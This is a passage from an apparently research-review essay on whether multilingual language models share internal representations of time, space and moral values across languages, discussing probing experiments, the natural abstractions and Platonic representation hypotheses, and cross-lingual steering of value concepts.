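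The researchers also compared the small Qwen model's hidden states at the end of each chain, using only pairs of versions that it answered correctly. States from English and Chinese chains with the cause first were the most alike in most layers, and all the versions became similar in the last layers. This suggests that the model can form much the same representation of a sequence from either language. However, the comparison leaves out wrong answers, where a language-specific habit would be most harmful.

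The language a model reasons in can also affect its answers in English. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had several models reason in one of 15 languages before answering open-ended questions in English. They sampled 15 answers to each question and counted how many were meaningfully different. For Qwen3-8B, the share of different answers was 28.6 per cent after reasoning in English, 29.0 after Chinese and 41.3 after Hebrew. The quality of the answers barely changed.

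The model's average hidden states while reasoning also differed by language at every layer shown, partly because it was writing in different languages. Greater variety in Hebrew need not come from Hebrew's concepts, because a model may be less consistent in a language it knows less well. A test of metaphor would have to check whether the answers changed in the direction that the language's metaphor predicts.

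### Basic words in 81 languages

None of these experiments measured where time words lie in relation to space words. In the broadest study of that general kind, Wang, Qin and Liu compared the distances among 196 basic words in 81 languages. They report dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the RSA score, so lower numbers mean a closer match and 1 means no match.

| Group of words | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
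|---|---|---|
| All 196 words | 0.910 | 0.932 |
| Sociocultural (59) | 0.874 | 0.922 |
| Grammar and function (21) | 0.892 | 0.967 |
| Body, people and perception (67) | 0.900 | 0.932 |
| Nature and motion (49) | 0.924 | 0.977 |

In both models, sociocultural words were the most alike across languages, and words for nature and motion were the least alike. The "sociocultural" group is loosely defined and includes colours, numbers, tools and actions such as cutting, along with three time words, "night", "day" and "year". Orderly sets such as the numbers could easily explain the group's lead, which is otherwise surprising because rivers and stones vary less from place to place than customs do. The result is not evidence about time in particular.

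The high dissimilarity scores probably understate what the languages share. Both models are encoders from around 2019, which turn text into hidden states but do not generate text. The researchers gave them each word alone, so the models had no context to show whether "back" meant a body part or a direction. They also used the last layer, although studies of other models find the most sharing in the middle layers. In their own supplement, dissimilarity for sociocultural words in mBERT was also lower in the middle, at 0.828 in layers 6 and 7 compared with 0.874 in the last layer.

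Still, the languages' rankings were more alike than expected by chance in every group, and related languages had more similar rankings. The models may be preserving real differences in how languages organise meaning. The pattern could also reflect spelling, because the researchers estimated relatedness from how similar the languages' words sound, and words that sound alike often share tokens.

The word list is the main limitation for studying metaphor. It lacks "front", "past" and "future", and the words "at" and "in" were dropped because the models gave no usable states for them in Japanese. The small relational words that express time in terms of space are hard to study one at a time, so a direct test needs whole sentences.

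### A direct test

The test would use one multilingual model and compare English with Aymara or Mandarin.

1. **Write the time sentences.** Native speakers write pairs that place the same event in the past or the future, such as a sister's wedding yesterday or tomorrow, without any spatial word. They write them from scratch instead of translating them.
2. **Write the space sentences.** These place the same object in front of or behind the speaker, such as a dog. Pan and colleagues offer a useful model, since they prepared separate wordings for the relative, intrinsic and absolute frames in each language. Here the speaker's own body should always supply the front.
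3. **Find the two directions.** At each layer, and at a word that both members of a pair share, subtract the average hidden state for the past sentences from the average for the future ones. Call the result t. Subtract the average for "behind" from the average for "in front" to get s.
4. **Measure the angle between them.** Calculate cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| |s|) in each language. A positive value links the future to the front, and a negative value links it to the back.
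5. **Intervene.** Change the spatial direction while the model reads about time, and see whether its conclusions about time change.

If all of a language's hidden states share the same offset, the subtraction in step 3 removes it, so the angle doesn't depend on where the language as a whole lies in the model's space.

The sign of the cosine can mislead if something other than metaphor connects the two directions. For example, "front" and "future" may both sound more favourable than "back" and "past". Suppose this adds 0.10 to the cosine in both languages, while the metaphor adds 0.05 in English and subtracts 0.05 in Aymara. The cosines are then 0.15 and 0.05, both positive even though the metaphors are opposite. It is safer to look at the difference between the languages, and to compare the results with those for contrasts that should have no link to time, such as hot and cold.

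Mandarin needs an extra control because *qián*, "front", occurs in both *qiántiān*, the day before yesterday, and *qiánjǐng*, a future prospect. If researchers mixed the two kinds of phrase, opposite links could cancel out and leave a cosine near zero, as if there were no link. They should calculate the cosine separately for phrases that put the past in front, phrases that put the future in front, and words such as *zuótiān* and *míngtiān* ("yesterday" and "tomorrow") that contain neither term. If the sign changes with the kind of phrase, the link depends on the wording. A link that remains with *zuótiān* and *míngtiān* would be more like a habit of thought.

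For the intervention, researchers could add s to the hidden states of a sentence that leaves the time of an event open, then ask the model whether the event has happened. They would compare the result with that of adding a random vector of the same length, as Liu and colleagues did. Removing the spatial direction would be even more informative. If u is s scaled to length 1, this replaces each hidden state z with z − (z · u)u. If the model can still answer the question about the woman's gestures, it does not need that direction to do so.

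Researchers should also test directions found in one language on the other, as An, Liu and colleagues did with historical periods. They should check that the model keeps writing in the original language, which it did not always do in that study.

### What each answer predicts

The table lists the expected results in English and Aymara if the model has one shared geometry, separate geometries, or a shared core with language-specific attachments. The last column covers a model with a single geometry that has the English metaphor built into it.

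| Measurement | One shared geometry | Separate geometries | Shared core with attachments | English metaphor everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link of future in English | None | Front | Front | Front |
| Link of future in Aymara | None | Back | Back | Front |
| Adding the English "later" direction in Aymara | Event moves later | No sensible effect | Event moves later | Event moves later |
| Adding the English "front" direction in Aymara | No change in time | No sensible effect | Event moves earlier | Event moves later |

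The angles alone can't separate the second and third answers, because both predict opposite links. The directions borrowed from English can.

A model could also keep the Aymara metaphor without any difference in the angles. Suppose it represents time as +1 for the future and −1 for the past, and language as +1 for English and −1 for Aymara. A later layer multiplies the two and outputs "front" if the product is positive. The future is then in front in English and behind in Aymara, even though both languages use the same directions for time and space. Researchers would have to patch the language and time signals together to find this mechanism, because it depends on the kind of interaction that Kadu and colleagues warn about.

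Interventions may also affect the three abilities differently, so researchers should run each intervention on a request to explain *nayra mara*, a sentence with a blank for *nayra* or *qhipa*, and the story about gestures. If removing the spatial direction changes only how the model fills in the blank, the model uses the metaphor in its writing but does not reason with it.

### Aymara and Mandarin as test cases

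Aymara gives the clearest prediction, because its older speakers consistently put the past in front, but it is also the harder language to test. Models have little Aymara text to learn from, and much of it is translated, for instance religious and official documents, so its wording may follow Spanish. A model could also learn a Spanish-like mapping from text originally written in Aymara, because younger speakers who are fluent in Spanish tend to put the future in front.

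A weak or absent link in Aymara would therefore be hard to interpret. Researchers would need to confirm that the model correctly handles ordinary Aymara sentences about where things are and when events happened before measuring any angles.

Mandarin avoids most of these problems. Models learn from a great deal of original Mandarin text, and several leading open models come from Chinese companies. Mandarin speakers are evenly divided on the front-back axis, so we can usefully predict only that the link between time and this axis will change with the wording. A firmer prediction is that the direction from earlier to later should line up with the direction from up to down more closely in Mandarin than in English, even in sentences with no vertical words.

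Researchers could also create an artificial language with a reversed metaphor. They could train two small models on the same English text and on this second language, with the future in front in one model's version and behind in the other's. Both models would get the same amount of text, with no Spanish influence. Any difference in their time-space angles larger than the variation between repeated training runs would come from the metaphor. Mukherjee and colleagues have shown that training dozens of small models that differ only in their second language is practical.

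## What follows for the natural abstractions hypothesis

Suppose the direct test found that a model uses one order of events for English and Aymara and adds each language's metaphor to it. There would still be two ways to explain the shared order. Events may have an order that any competent learner has to track, or the sharing may come from how people built and trained the model. The natural abstractions hypothesis is the best-known version of the first explanation. John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides it into claims that could be true or false separately:

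- **The world abstracts well.** Whatever matters about a system from far away is much simpler than the system itself.
- **People use those abstractions.** The simple summaries are the concepts of everyday thought.
- **Other learners converge on them.** Many kinds of mind or machine learn roughly the same summaries.

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone deciding whether to put a hand in it needs to know little more than its temperature. People have a concept of temperature, and if the hypothesis is right, most other learners that deal with gases will have one too. Wentworth expects this would make AI alignment much simpler, because AI systems would think in concepts people already have.

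### Natural latents

A shared concept is useful for communication only if each side can find it in the other's way of thinking. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when an observer can be certain of this. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them differently. Each explanation uses a **latent**, a quantity the observer infers instead of seeing directly. Alice's latent, Λ, is a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions.

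**Mediation** means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. For someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

**Redundancy** means that Alice could work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. If H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, then

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately, for two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either part, and once Alice knows that reading, she can't learn anything more about the motions of the molecules in one part by observing those in the other. The bias of a loaded die also meets both conditions for two batches of 500 rolls.

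If Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, then Bob's determines Alice's. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything Alice computes from X₁ is independent of anything she computes from X₂. But she gets the same value of Λ from both. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it does not vary, so Λ must have a single value for each value of Bob's latent. Bob's explanation therefore contains Alice's concept, though it may contain more.

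Alice also needs redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, and then Alice's latent would have to be recoverable from X₁ alone. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from X₂ alone as well. Therefore, if both latents mediate, Alice can guarantee a translation into Bob's terms only if hers is natural.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most twice that, about 0.12 bits.

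### Two accounts of the same events

Let X₁ be an English account of a flood, a wedding and an election in one village, and let X₂ be an Aymara account by another witness. Three events can happen in six orders, so a reader who knows nothing about their order starts with log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of uncertainty. Either account would remove nearly all of that uncertainty, and so would a Yucatec Maya account, even without words for "before" and "after".

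The spatial metaphor is different. Suppose the reader initially thinks each language is equally likely to place the future in front or behind. The table shows how much doubt remains after the reader reads one account whose author uses the language's usual metaphors.

| Question | After the English account | After the Aymara account |
|---|---|---|
| In what order did the events happen? | about 0 bits | about 0 bits |
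| Where does English place the future? | about 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Where does Aymara place the future? | 1 bit | about 0 bits |

The order of events is redundant across the two accounts, but neither language's convention for placing time in space is. If Bob's latent were the Aymara account itself, Alice could recover the order from it but not the English convention.

The order alone does not meet the mediation condition. Both accounts also name the bride and describe the flood, so they remain related even for a reader who knows the order. But the theorem requires only redundancy on Alice's side, so any latent that explains everything the two accounts have in common, including a natural latent if they have one, will determine the order.

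A reversed metaphor is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis. A commenter on an essay about natural abstractions drew a similar distinction between distance, which every culture should come to recognise, and the metre, which is one of many units cultures have used, like the yard and the cubit.

The metaphor can still be natural over a different pair of observables. If X₁ and X₂ are two long English books, a reader can learn from either that English puts the future in front, just as they could learn a die's bias from either batch of rolls. So a model trained on both languages would have reason to learn one order of events for all its text and one metaphor for each language, which is the shared core with language-specific attachments.

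However, the theorem concerns information, not geometry. "Bob's latent determines Alice's" means only that some rule maps Bob's latent to Alice's, and that rule may be very complicated. For example, one learner could represent ten events as points along a line, while another could store which event came first in each of the 45 pairs. Each could recover the other's version, but their spaces would have quite different shapes. Natural latents therefore don't require a shared geometry, so a low RSA score would not refute them.

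The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent contains the least information that can mediate between the observables, so it suits a system that can pass along only a little information. It also contains the most information that every observable reveals, so it suits a system that must still work when one of its inputs is missing.

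### Whether the hypothesis could fail

If defenders of the natural abstractions hypothesis can call every shared concept natural and every unshared one a convention, no result about languages could count against the hypothesis. Alfred Harwood (2024) makes this objection more generally in *Abstractions are not Natural*. A learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and a tarantula will not form the concept of Bulgaria, but a defender can blame the camera in the first case and the tarantula's brain in the second.

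Harwood's example is a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white. One learner earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another earns points for a white rim and a black centre. They see the same grid and have the same memory limits, but the first would probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre". Harwood argues that if the hypothesis holds only for learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

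In a comment on Harwood's essay, Wentworth accepted only one of these conditions, that learners must deal with mostly the same environment. Different senses slow convergence but do not prevent it. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Wentworth said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that learners with fairly general abilities fail to converge when their goals and limits differ. The learners in the grid game lack such abilities because each has a single narrow task.

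This reply makes the hypothesis testable only if researchers can judge how general a learner's abilities are without looking at its concepts. Otherwise they could dismiss any learner with strange concepts as too narrow. They would also have to name the observables and the supposedly natural concept before running the experiment. For the order of events, the following results would then count against the hypothesis:

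- A capable model answers questions about order equally well in English and Aymara, but no reasonably simple map turns the states it uses in one language into those it uses in the other.
- Several models predict the same texts equally well and at similar cost, but each organises events by a different scheme. Wentworth expects a limited set of natural abstractions, not a continuous range of equally good ones.
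- A model that predicts text and a model that controls a robot both have to deal with sequences of events, but they have no representation of order in common.

A model that put the future behind the speaker in every language would not count against the hypothesis, because the model would only have learned the wrong convention for most of those languages.

### From one model to many

It takes several steps to get from a shared geometry in one model to a natural abstraction:

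1. The model represents the order of events in the same way in many languages.
2. It does so because events have that order, not because one network had to handle every language or because translators had already matched the texts.
3. Models trained separately, on other data, represent the order in the same way.
4. They do so because of the world, not because people made them and their data.

The evidence that languages share concepts within a model comes mostly from nouns and, for time, from the past tense, so even this starting point is only partly supported.

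One objection to inferring that shared representations reflect the events themselves is that a network with limited capacity reuses its machinery to save space. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that this is exactly how they expect learners to find natural latents. Sharing saves space only where the languages have something in common, and a network cannot merge two opposite metaphors without making mistakes.

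But networks do make such mistakes. GPT-4o followed the English convention for "in front of" when answering in Tamil and Hausa, whose speakers usually follow other conventions. Sharing alone is therefore weak evidence that a concept is natural. The evidence would be stronger if a model shared what the languages have in common and kept their conventions separate.

Translated texts raise a different problem, because the pairs directly indicate which expressions belong together. Körner and colleagues' main model learned from many such pairs. In the terms of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a translator has copied the order of events from X₁ into X₂, so the redundancy is real but was put there by a person. This is why the village example needs two witnesses who write independently. A defender of the hypothesis can point out that translators succeed only because both languages can express the same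 order, but that fact about languages leaves open whether a model would have found the order without the translator's help.

Researchers can avoid the pressure on a single network that handles several languages by comparing separate networks. Zhou and colleagues did this with their nine small models, each of which handled only one language, and a rotation matched most sentences to their translations. But texts in different languages still include versions of the same books and news stories. Comparing models that learn from text with models that learn from images would be a more demanding test.

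### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest other pictures in an image model's space. They then found the ten captions nearest to its own caption in a language model's space, and counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten pictures. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image models, but the overlap is small. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give a score of 0.135 for one pair of models,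 or between one and two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can appear more similar to each other than smaller ones do, even when their representations are unrelated. Larger models' hidden states contain more numbers, which raises many similarity scores by chance. Larger models also have more layers, so when researchers report only the best match between any two layers, they are more likely to find a high score by chance.

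To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, found the highest score again, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and c is the score that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled ones exceed, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if s is below c. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 where c is 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 where c is 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large model's apparent lead turns into a deficit.

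Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The table shows how strongly each measure rose with the language model's capability. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is related to RSA but compares the sizes of all the similarities between items instead of their ranks.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
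| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The Aristotelian representation hypothesis is the weaker claim that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the overall shape of the space. It is named after Aristotle because he wrote about relations between things.

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap considers only nearby items and ignores how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances. The measure counts the links that the language model's and the image model's minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and for 1,024 items it has 1,023 links.

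All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain. Pairs with a high neighbour overlap also shared many links, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depended on how well the two models agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ),

where a and b are the lengths in the two models, each scaled by the typical size of its own space. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

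| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Spanning tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Part of this collapse is built into the formula, since at τ = 0.01 a 10 per cent difference in length counts as almost complete disagreement. The advantage of larger models also faded as the criterion grew stricter, which is more informative. The near and far measures fell almost together and separated mainly at the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, where 89.7 per cent of model pairs still beat chance on neighbours but only 40.2 per cent did on trees. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items belong together, both nearby and across the whole space, but much less on distances.

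In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues had already questioned whether the evidence from nearest neighbours shows that image and language models agree on details. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may simply be the only other vehicle. Among millions, the nearest neighbour in an image model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the two kinds of model's neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only if the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. Two image models continued to agree on their ten nearest neighbours as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues infer that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found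 that improvements in recent language models no longer brought them closer to image models.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the latest contribution, reopens part of the dispute. It reports that about 88 per cent of the links shared between spanning trees join an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree test therefore mostly repeats the neighbour test and adds little evidence about the whole space.

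Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the calibration. The chance level of CKA is highest in layers that spread their information over many dimensions, and these may not be the layers where two models are similar. Subtracting the chance level of the highest score can therefore remove a real trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on the shape of the whole space.

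They explain the disagreement by saying that the researchers tested claims of different strength. If one model's distances match another's except that short distances are stretched more than long ones, every item keeps the same neighbours and all distances keep their order, but CKA falls. Shi and colleagues prove that two idealised learners with different training objectives would be related in this way. In terms of the five meanings of "one geometry", separate models clearly share some neighbour relations, may share the order of distances, and have not been shown to share a shape.

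None of these comparisons tested how models represent time. A photograph of a bridge can't show the concept "next year", and a caption rarely describes a sequence of events. The results support convergence on kinds of object, but testing for convergence on the order of events would need a separate experiment.

### Data and designs that people chose

Two models trained on human writing may agree because they learned from the same source, whether or not that source is right. Even an image model trained without text learns from photographs that people took of things they cared about, at a scale they could see, and text is an even narrower sample of the world. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, in a 2026 discussion of the Platonic hypothesis, adds that the items researchers choose for the comparison also affect how similar two models appear.

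Similar designs can also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. Shuffling corrects for agreement between unrelated items, but it does not remove this effect, because two untrained models of similar design can respond alike to the same sentence. Training made the models less alike overall, though it may still have made them more alike on particular concepts.

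The structure that models share may also reflect which words occur together. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. Concepts from the same topic formed reliable clusters in three, but synonyms that looked unrelated did so in only one. A model that represented the underlying concepts should have clustered synonyms at least as reliably.

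*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore argues that the evidence fits a much weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, develops a similar alternative by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to swim fast through water and both started with a backbone. Squid also live in water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. Likewise, learners may converge on a concept because they have similar data, designs and tasks, and diverge when one of these changes.

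The essay's main example is image recognition. Ordinary image models agree with people about what an apple looks like until someone adds a faint pattern of noise, which can make a model classify the apple as a toaster. Models trained to give consistent answers at several resolutions are much harder to fool. An attacker who wants one to mistake a cloud for a mountain has to add a dark outline that makes the cloud look more like a mountain to people too. So an image model can learn a human-like concept, but whether it does depends on how it is designed.

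Defenders of the hypothesis have two good replies. The first is that human text also records the world. If independent witnesses in every language report the flood before the wedding, the most likely reason is that the flood came first. The second is that the metaphors also come from humans, yet they vary between communities, so human origin can't by itself explain why the order of events stays the same. That order could still come from something all people share, such as human memory.

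The other reply, made in a comment on the essay, is that the most important pressures are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and nearly every learner faces both. If those pressures are enough to produce a concept, calling it convergent or natural makes little practical difference. The two hypotheses differ over concepts that also require a particular body, task or design.

Learning the order of events probably requires nothing of that kind. Causes come before their effects, so order helps a learner predict almost anything, whether its data come from novels or earthquake sensors. This makes order one of the most favourable cases for the hypothesis, so finding that models share it would be weak evidence that they also share concepts such as poverty or politeness, whose boundaries depend much more on the people who use them.

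## Whether value concepts carry over between languages

Fairness is a harder case than the order of events because what counts as fair depends much more on the people judging it. An English speaker and a Hindi speaker may both call an act unfair but disagree about whether to excuse it. Researchers have measured several different things to test whether a model's values carry over between languages, and a model can do well on one measure and fail on another.

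### Four things that could carry over

| What carries over | What this would mean for fairness |
|---|---|
| Recognition | A fairness direction computed from English texts separates fair acts from unfair ones in Hindi texts |
| Relations | Fairness is as close to honesty, and as far from loyalty, in Hindi as in English |
| Weight | When fairness conflicts with loyalty, it wins equally often in both languages |
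| Effect on behaviour | Adding the English fairness direction makes the model act more fairly in Hindi |

Suppose a father hires his son over a better-qualified stranger. Two people can agree that this is unfair to the stranger and loyal to the son, but disagree about whether the father did wrong because they weigh fairness and loyalty differently. Similarly, a fairness direction could separate fair acts from unfair ones in both languages even if it affects the model's later layers more in one language than in the other, or doesn't affect them at all.

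Verdicts can differ even when recognition and weights are the same. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe a model's moral judgements with the formula

log(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

P is the probability that the model answers that someone did wrong. Each s is the prominence of a consideration, such as care or loyalty, in the story, each w is its weight, and b is the model's general severity. Suppose that concern for the stranger adds 0.9 to the total and loyalty to the son subtracts 0.6. If b is 0.1 in English, the total is 0.4 and P is about 60 per cent. If b is −0.6 in Chinese, the total is −0.3 and P is about 43 per cent. The model is therefore more likely to condemn the father than to excuse him in English, but not in Chinese, although each value has the same weight in both languages.

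A model might recognise fairness in every language but weigh it differently in each. This would resemble a model that represents the order of events the same way in every language but reverses their spatial direction in Aymara. The difference in values would matter more in practice, because the weight given to fairness decides whether a stranger gets a job, while people who picture next year in opposite places still arrive at a wedding on the same day.

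The comparison also breaks down because the actual order of events fixes the core of time concepts, but philosophers dispute whether anything comparable fixes a value. A flood that came before a wedding did so whatever anyone says, and a model that has the order wrong will make worse predictions. Moral realists hold that some acts are unfair whatever people think of them, while their opponents hold that unfairness depends on people's attitudes or agreements. If the opponents are right, speakers of two languages could weigh fairness differently without either group being mistaken.

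### Recognising a value in another language

In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test that covered 16 languages and seven concepts: commonsense morality, deontology (judging acts by duties), utilitarianism (judging them by consequences), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. For each concept and language, they used pairs of opposite texts, such as a harmless request and a harmful one, to compute a **value vector**, the concept direction for that value. They then tested whether the vector scored the right text higher in new pairs, where guessing would succeed half the time.

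Even the smallest models were right more than 65 per cent of the time in every language known to be in their training text. This included Chichewa, which made up only 0.00007 per cent of the training text for BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models. The largest BLOOMZ model tested was right more than 81 per cent of the time in ten of its 12 languages.

The vectors for the same value were less consistent across languages. In LLaMA2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, the English vectors differed from those of the other languages. In BLOOMZ, the outliers were the four languages with the least training text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa. Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the same family, still had very similar vectors, as did Swahili and Chichewa.

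Value vectors also transferred mostly one way. In LLaMA2 and Qwen, a vector from a dominant language often detected a value in another language at least as well as that language's own vector did, but the reverse was less common. English vectors may contain less noise, as with the English steering directions of Schut and colleagues, so the pattern need not mean that the languages have different concepts. Xu and colleagues report that differences in accuracy do not fully explain the pattern.

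Xu and colleagues could not have found a community's own idea of fairness, because they machine-translated all their test items from English. Their fairness items came from a dataset about stereotypes, so the vector represents one English-language notion of fairness in 16 languages. The researchers acknowledge this and leave cultural differences to later work.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tested far more concepts in newer models. They had two language models write about two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. The stories were in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German, and the two stories in each matched pair started from the same situation. The researchers computed a vector for each pair of opposites from stories in four languages and tested it on the fifth. For example, a story about compassion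 should score higher on the compassion–cruelty vector than a story about cruelty. The median probability of a correct ranking was 0.997 to 0.999 in the three models tested.

The vector from the held-out language also pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector from the other four, with a median cosine of 0.947 to 0.959. However, the vectors for two different concepts can be about this close. In Qwen3-8B, where the median was 0.948, the vectors for "warmth versus coldness" and "empathy versus indifference" had a cosine of 0.943. Sampling error probably explains little of the difference between languages, because vectors from separate sets of 250 stories had a cosine of about 0.99.

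Mandarin stood apart from the other four languages. Its vectors were displaced by 9 to 12 per cent of the average vector's length, and one direction shared by all the concepts accounted for 18 to 25 per cent of the variation in this displacement. This shared part could come from writing style, since it affects unrelated concepts alike. The rest could include real differences in meaning, such as what counts as loyalty, but it also includes noise.

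The value pairs truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism were among the 5 per cent of concept pairs whose vectors needed the most stories to stabilise. Stories about the two sides of each pair use similar words, so a model has to distinguish them by what a character does with those words.

As with the translated items, a single description defined each concept for all five languages. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a model can recognise one definition of loyalty in many languages, but not that it would form the same concept from texts Mandarin and German speakers wrote for themselves.

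Neither study compared the relations among values between languages, though Scherbakov and colleagues compared them between models. A typical concept's similarities to the other 1,035 concepts ranked in almost the same order in all three models, with a rank correlation of 0.987. But they had averaged each vector over five languages, which weakens anything peculiar to one language, just as it removed the "avocado" meaning of the French word *avocat*. Researchers could use the data to test languages directly by computing the vectors separately for each language and comparing the distances among them with RSA.

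### Steering behaviour in another language

Scherbakov and colleagues also tried steering Qwen3-8B in seven languages, adding Korean and Arabic to the five used for the stories. They used 20 feature pairs, not all of them about values, and three everyday prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the intended concept.

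| Language of the prompt | Weakest steering | Medium | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German and Spanish | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mandarin | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Russian, Korean and Arabic | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These scores are close to zero in every group. At the medium and strongest settings, the whole score came from one pair, the use of the first person, where the model's output had broken down into repetitions of "I". At the strongest setting, 75 per cent of the output for Russian, Korean and Arabic prompts was in the wrong script.

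The result is little evidence either way on whether values transfer, because steering failed in English too. The same vectors worked well in the main experiment, where Qwen3-8B averaged 1.24 out of 2 on a stricter scale that also counted relevance and fluency. A difference in scaling made the multilingual steering 10 to 16 times stronger at the same nominal setting. Even the weakest multilingual setting was at least twice as strong as the strongest setting in the main experiment, which already made many of Qwen's answers repetitive. A fair test would repeat the experiment at normal strength, with prompts that give the model a chance to express the value.

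*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) had more success with values that did not originate in English. It covers 12 dimensions of "Chinese Social Values", at the national, societal and personal levels, using 86,400 dilemma items in six languages. Each item offers one action that fits a value and one that conflicts with it. Models often responded differently to the same dilemma in different languages, but vectors computed from hidden states steered them towards the Chinese values across languages.

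This suggests that the same direction in the model can affect how it acts on a value in several languages, even though without steering the model favours that value more in some languages than in others.

### The same dilemma with a different verdict

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compared moral judgements in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish across 13 open models. One of their four datasets contains dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged, which avoids the problem of translation. The researchers scored how well the models matched the majority judgement of those speakers, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

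A model may score low in Hindi because it understands Hindi less well, or because the speakers disagreed more with each other, so a low score does not by itself show that the model has different values in Hindi. But the scores are evidence against the idea that models adopt the values of whichever community's language they are using.

Farid and colleagues then tested whether the moral values of the people who had judged each dilemma, as measured by a questionnaire, predicted the models' choices. Concern for care did not predict the choices in any language. Fairness predicted them in opposite directions in English and Spanish, and no value predicted them in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The researchers see little evidence here of a value structure shared across languages.

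That conclusion applies only to this analysis, and a lack of correlation can also result from too little data. In another analysis, which used the moral words in translated dilemmas as predictors, English, Russian and Chinese showed the same pattern. Words about care and fairness made the models more likely to call an act permissible, while words about loyalty, authority and sanctity made them less likely to.

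The models' explanations were more alike than their verdicts. One model, Qwen-3.5-27B, most often gave utilitarian reasons in five languages and reasons of duty in Hindi. But written explanations may not show what produced a verdict, and a model could learn one style of moral explanation during its training as an assistant and use it in every language.

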